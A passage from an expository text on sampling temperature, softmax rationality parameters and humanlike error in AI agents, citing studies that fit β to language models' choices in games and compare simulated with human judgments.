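For an action that takes a single token, 1/t does the same job as β. Most actions take more than one token or allow more than one wording, and then the two can come apart. Suppose a model can recommend route A in only one way, with a probability of 40% at temperature 1, and can recommend B with any of three opening words, each with a probability of 20%. It recommends B 60% of the time. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities before rescaling them, so the model now recommends A with probability

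0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04) = 57%

and near temperature 0 it always recommends A. Lowering the temperature has reversed its favourite action. Raising β in a softmax over actions could not do this, because the most valuable action is always the most likely one. The problem resembles the red and blue buses, with wordings in place of colours.

Temperature also affects any reasoning the model writes before it acts. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing a false step, about 18% of 200-token traces will contain at least one. A model may notice and correct some of these steps, but the same temperature can still produce more mistakes on a task that needs more reasoning. This is like the inference noise in people's judgments of cards.

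Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, measured the relationship for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. They described two boxes with different mixtures of red and blue balls and asked the model which box a ball had come from. They asked 400 versions of the problem 20 times each at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and fitted a softmax curve to the answers.

The fitted β was close to infinity at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. The model became noisier as the temperature rose, but β did not fall in proportion to 1/t, which would have halved it to about 6.6 between 0.5 and 1. This might be because some answers took several tokens, or because the model's scores did not follow the probabilities exactly. The curves do not show which explanation is right. A designer who wants a particular β therefore has to measure it for the task instead of calculating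 it from the temperature.

### Noise that helps a group

Huang and colleagues had another reason to make agents noisy, since copies that always give the same answer add nothing to a vote. A single answer from GPT-4o-mini was slightly better at temperature 0, both on the boxes and on 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions, but the noisier settings did better when three or five answers went to a vote.

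Adding noise to artificial agents can be useful even when they don't need to resemble people, because it can convey the strength of an adviser's evidence. Suppose several advisers see independent evidence about a share and receive 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Perfect advisers say "sell" whether buying has an expected value of −0.2 or −1. Softmax advisers with β = 2.5 say "buy" 27% of the time in the first case and less than 1% in the second, so a few votes to buy suggest that the evidence against it is weak. In the researchers' example, one noisy adviser earns 0.43 on average and one perfect adviser earns 0.50. When their advice is combined optimally, a team of noisy advisers earns 0.51, while a team of perfect ones still earns 0.50.

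### What fitted rationality measures

Researchers sometimes fit β to a language model's choices and treat it as a measure of the model's rationality. Suppose the model's scores for its actions are κ times their utilities. Sampling at temperature t then gives

β = κ / t

and the choices reveal only this ratio. A model with κ = 1 at temperature 2 behaves exactly like one with κ = 0.5 at temperature 1.

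Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, warn against overinterpreting such estimates. They re-examined 1,855 games among seven language models, all at temperature 1. In one game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and announces a number that is supposed to be at least as high. Players earn points for making the higher announcement or for catching an opponent's bluff.

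The fitted β ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that these values reflect both the models' preferences and the settings that turn scores into text. The estimates also depend on the payoffs, and the fitting formula did not match the game's real payoffs. Assuming that each language model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well as every quantal response model they tried.

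The wording of the instructions could greatly affect how often a model bluffed. When GPT-4o-mini held a number from 1 to 3, it bluffed 8% of the time under the original instructions and 67% under a formal description of the same game. Claude Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time under both. The formal version also omitted the word "bluff" and displayed the range of legal claims more prominently, so the formal style itself may not have caused GPT-4o-mini's increase.

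The audit also found that the researchers had mistaken interrupted deliberation for strategy. They had limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2, a reasoning model, usually ran out before giving an answer. Each time it ran out, their software silently recorded a default announcement of 1, which can't be a bluff. This happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 turns in that game, so the first version of the study had described the software's default move instead of the model's play. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the result.

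A high β does not always mean good judgment, either. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied language models that choose which group to join. They point out that an agent can consistently prefer a worse group and still help to keep the groups stable. They estimated β as one divided by the difference in value below which a model's choices became nearly random. For GPT-4 that difference was about 0.15, which gives a β of about 6.7. But with that β, softmax picks the better of two options that differ by 0.15 about 73% of the time, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as nearly random.

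### Do noisy models resemble people?

Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with a theory of noisy choice, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun chose not to compare their estimates with estimates for humans. A good fit to softmax therefore does not show that the models in either study make errors the way people do.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had language models play many different people in four classic experiments and compared the results with human data. The more recent models reproduced the main findings of three of the experiments. In the fourth, which asked for numerical estimates of general facts, people's guesses were scattered and often far from the truth, but some of the more advanced models gave exactly the right answer for most of the simulated people. The researchers called this hyper-accuracy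 distortion.

Raising a model's temperature would scatter its answers, but probably not the way people's are scattered. Suppose the correct answer is 660, people's guesses average 400 with a standard deviation of 200, and a model always answers 660. Adding zero-mean noise with the same standard deviation would reproduce the spread but leave the average 260 above people's, so the simulated answers would become less accurate without reproducing people's tendency to underestimate.

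Noise is more plausible when people's errors vary from one occasion to the next, as they mostly did in the experiments with cards. Even then, the amount of noise has to depend on the right factors. In matching pennies, no value of β in the quantal response model matched how strongly people reacted to the prizes. A researcher who wants to simulate people should therefore compare the whole distribution of answers with human data for each question, instead of adjusting the temperature until the average score looks human.

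### Choosing how an agent should err

The methods differ in what a designer can control and in how well anyone has tested them.

| Method | What the designer sets | Typical mistakes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in move scores | Size of the bonuses | Vary between games; usually cheap except at low levels | Ratings from games between programs |
| Smaller search budget | Depth, positions or time | Repeatable; miss what lies beyond the search | Depth-limited Stockfish matched 33–41% of human moves |
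| Training on human games | Rating of the players in the data | Those common at that rating | Maia matched 46–53% |
| Search near a human policy | Weight on search results (β) | Human habits that the search does not overrule | More accurate than imitation in chess and Go |
| Sampling temperature | Randomness of each token | Slips in the reasoning or the answer | Choices roughly fit softmax in one task; not tested against people there |

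Noise may be enough for a program that people play casually, because the player mainly needs a fair chance of winning. A program used for coaching should also make humanlike mistakes. A student who learns to punish a program for ignoring obvious recaptures has learned little that will help against people, so a network trained on human games would be a better practice opponent.

A partner that plans around human mistakes needs accurate probabilities for them, including the rare ones. Suppose a driver at a junction has a 95% chance of giving way. A model that always predicts the most likely action will be right 95% of the time, but a car that relied on it would never slow down for the other 5%. The share of correct predictions does not measure how accurate a model's probabilities are.

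Training on human errors also requires records of people in similar situations. Maia was trained on millions of games between players rated 1100 to 1900, and its accuracy fell for players above that range. Such records may not exist for a new auction or an unfamiliar kind of road. A designer can still add noise or shorten the agent's search, but she will need at least a small trial with people to check whether the agent errs where they do.
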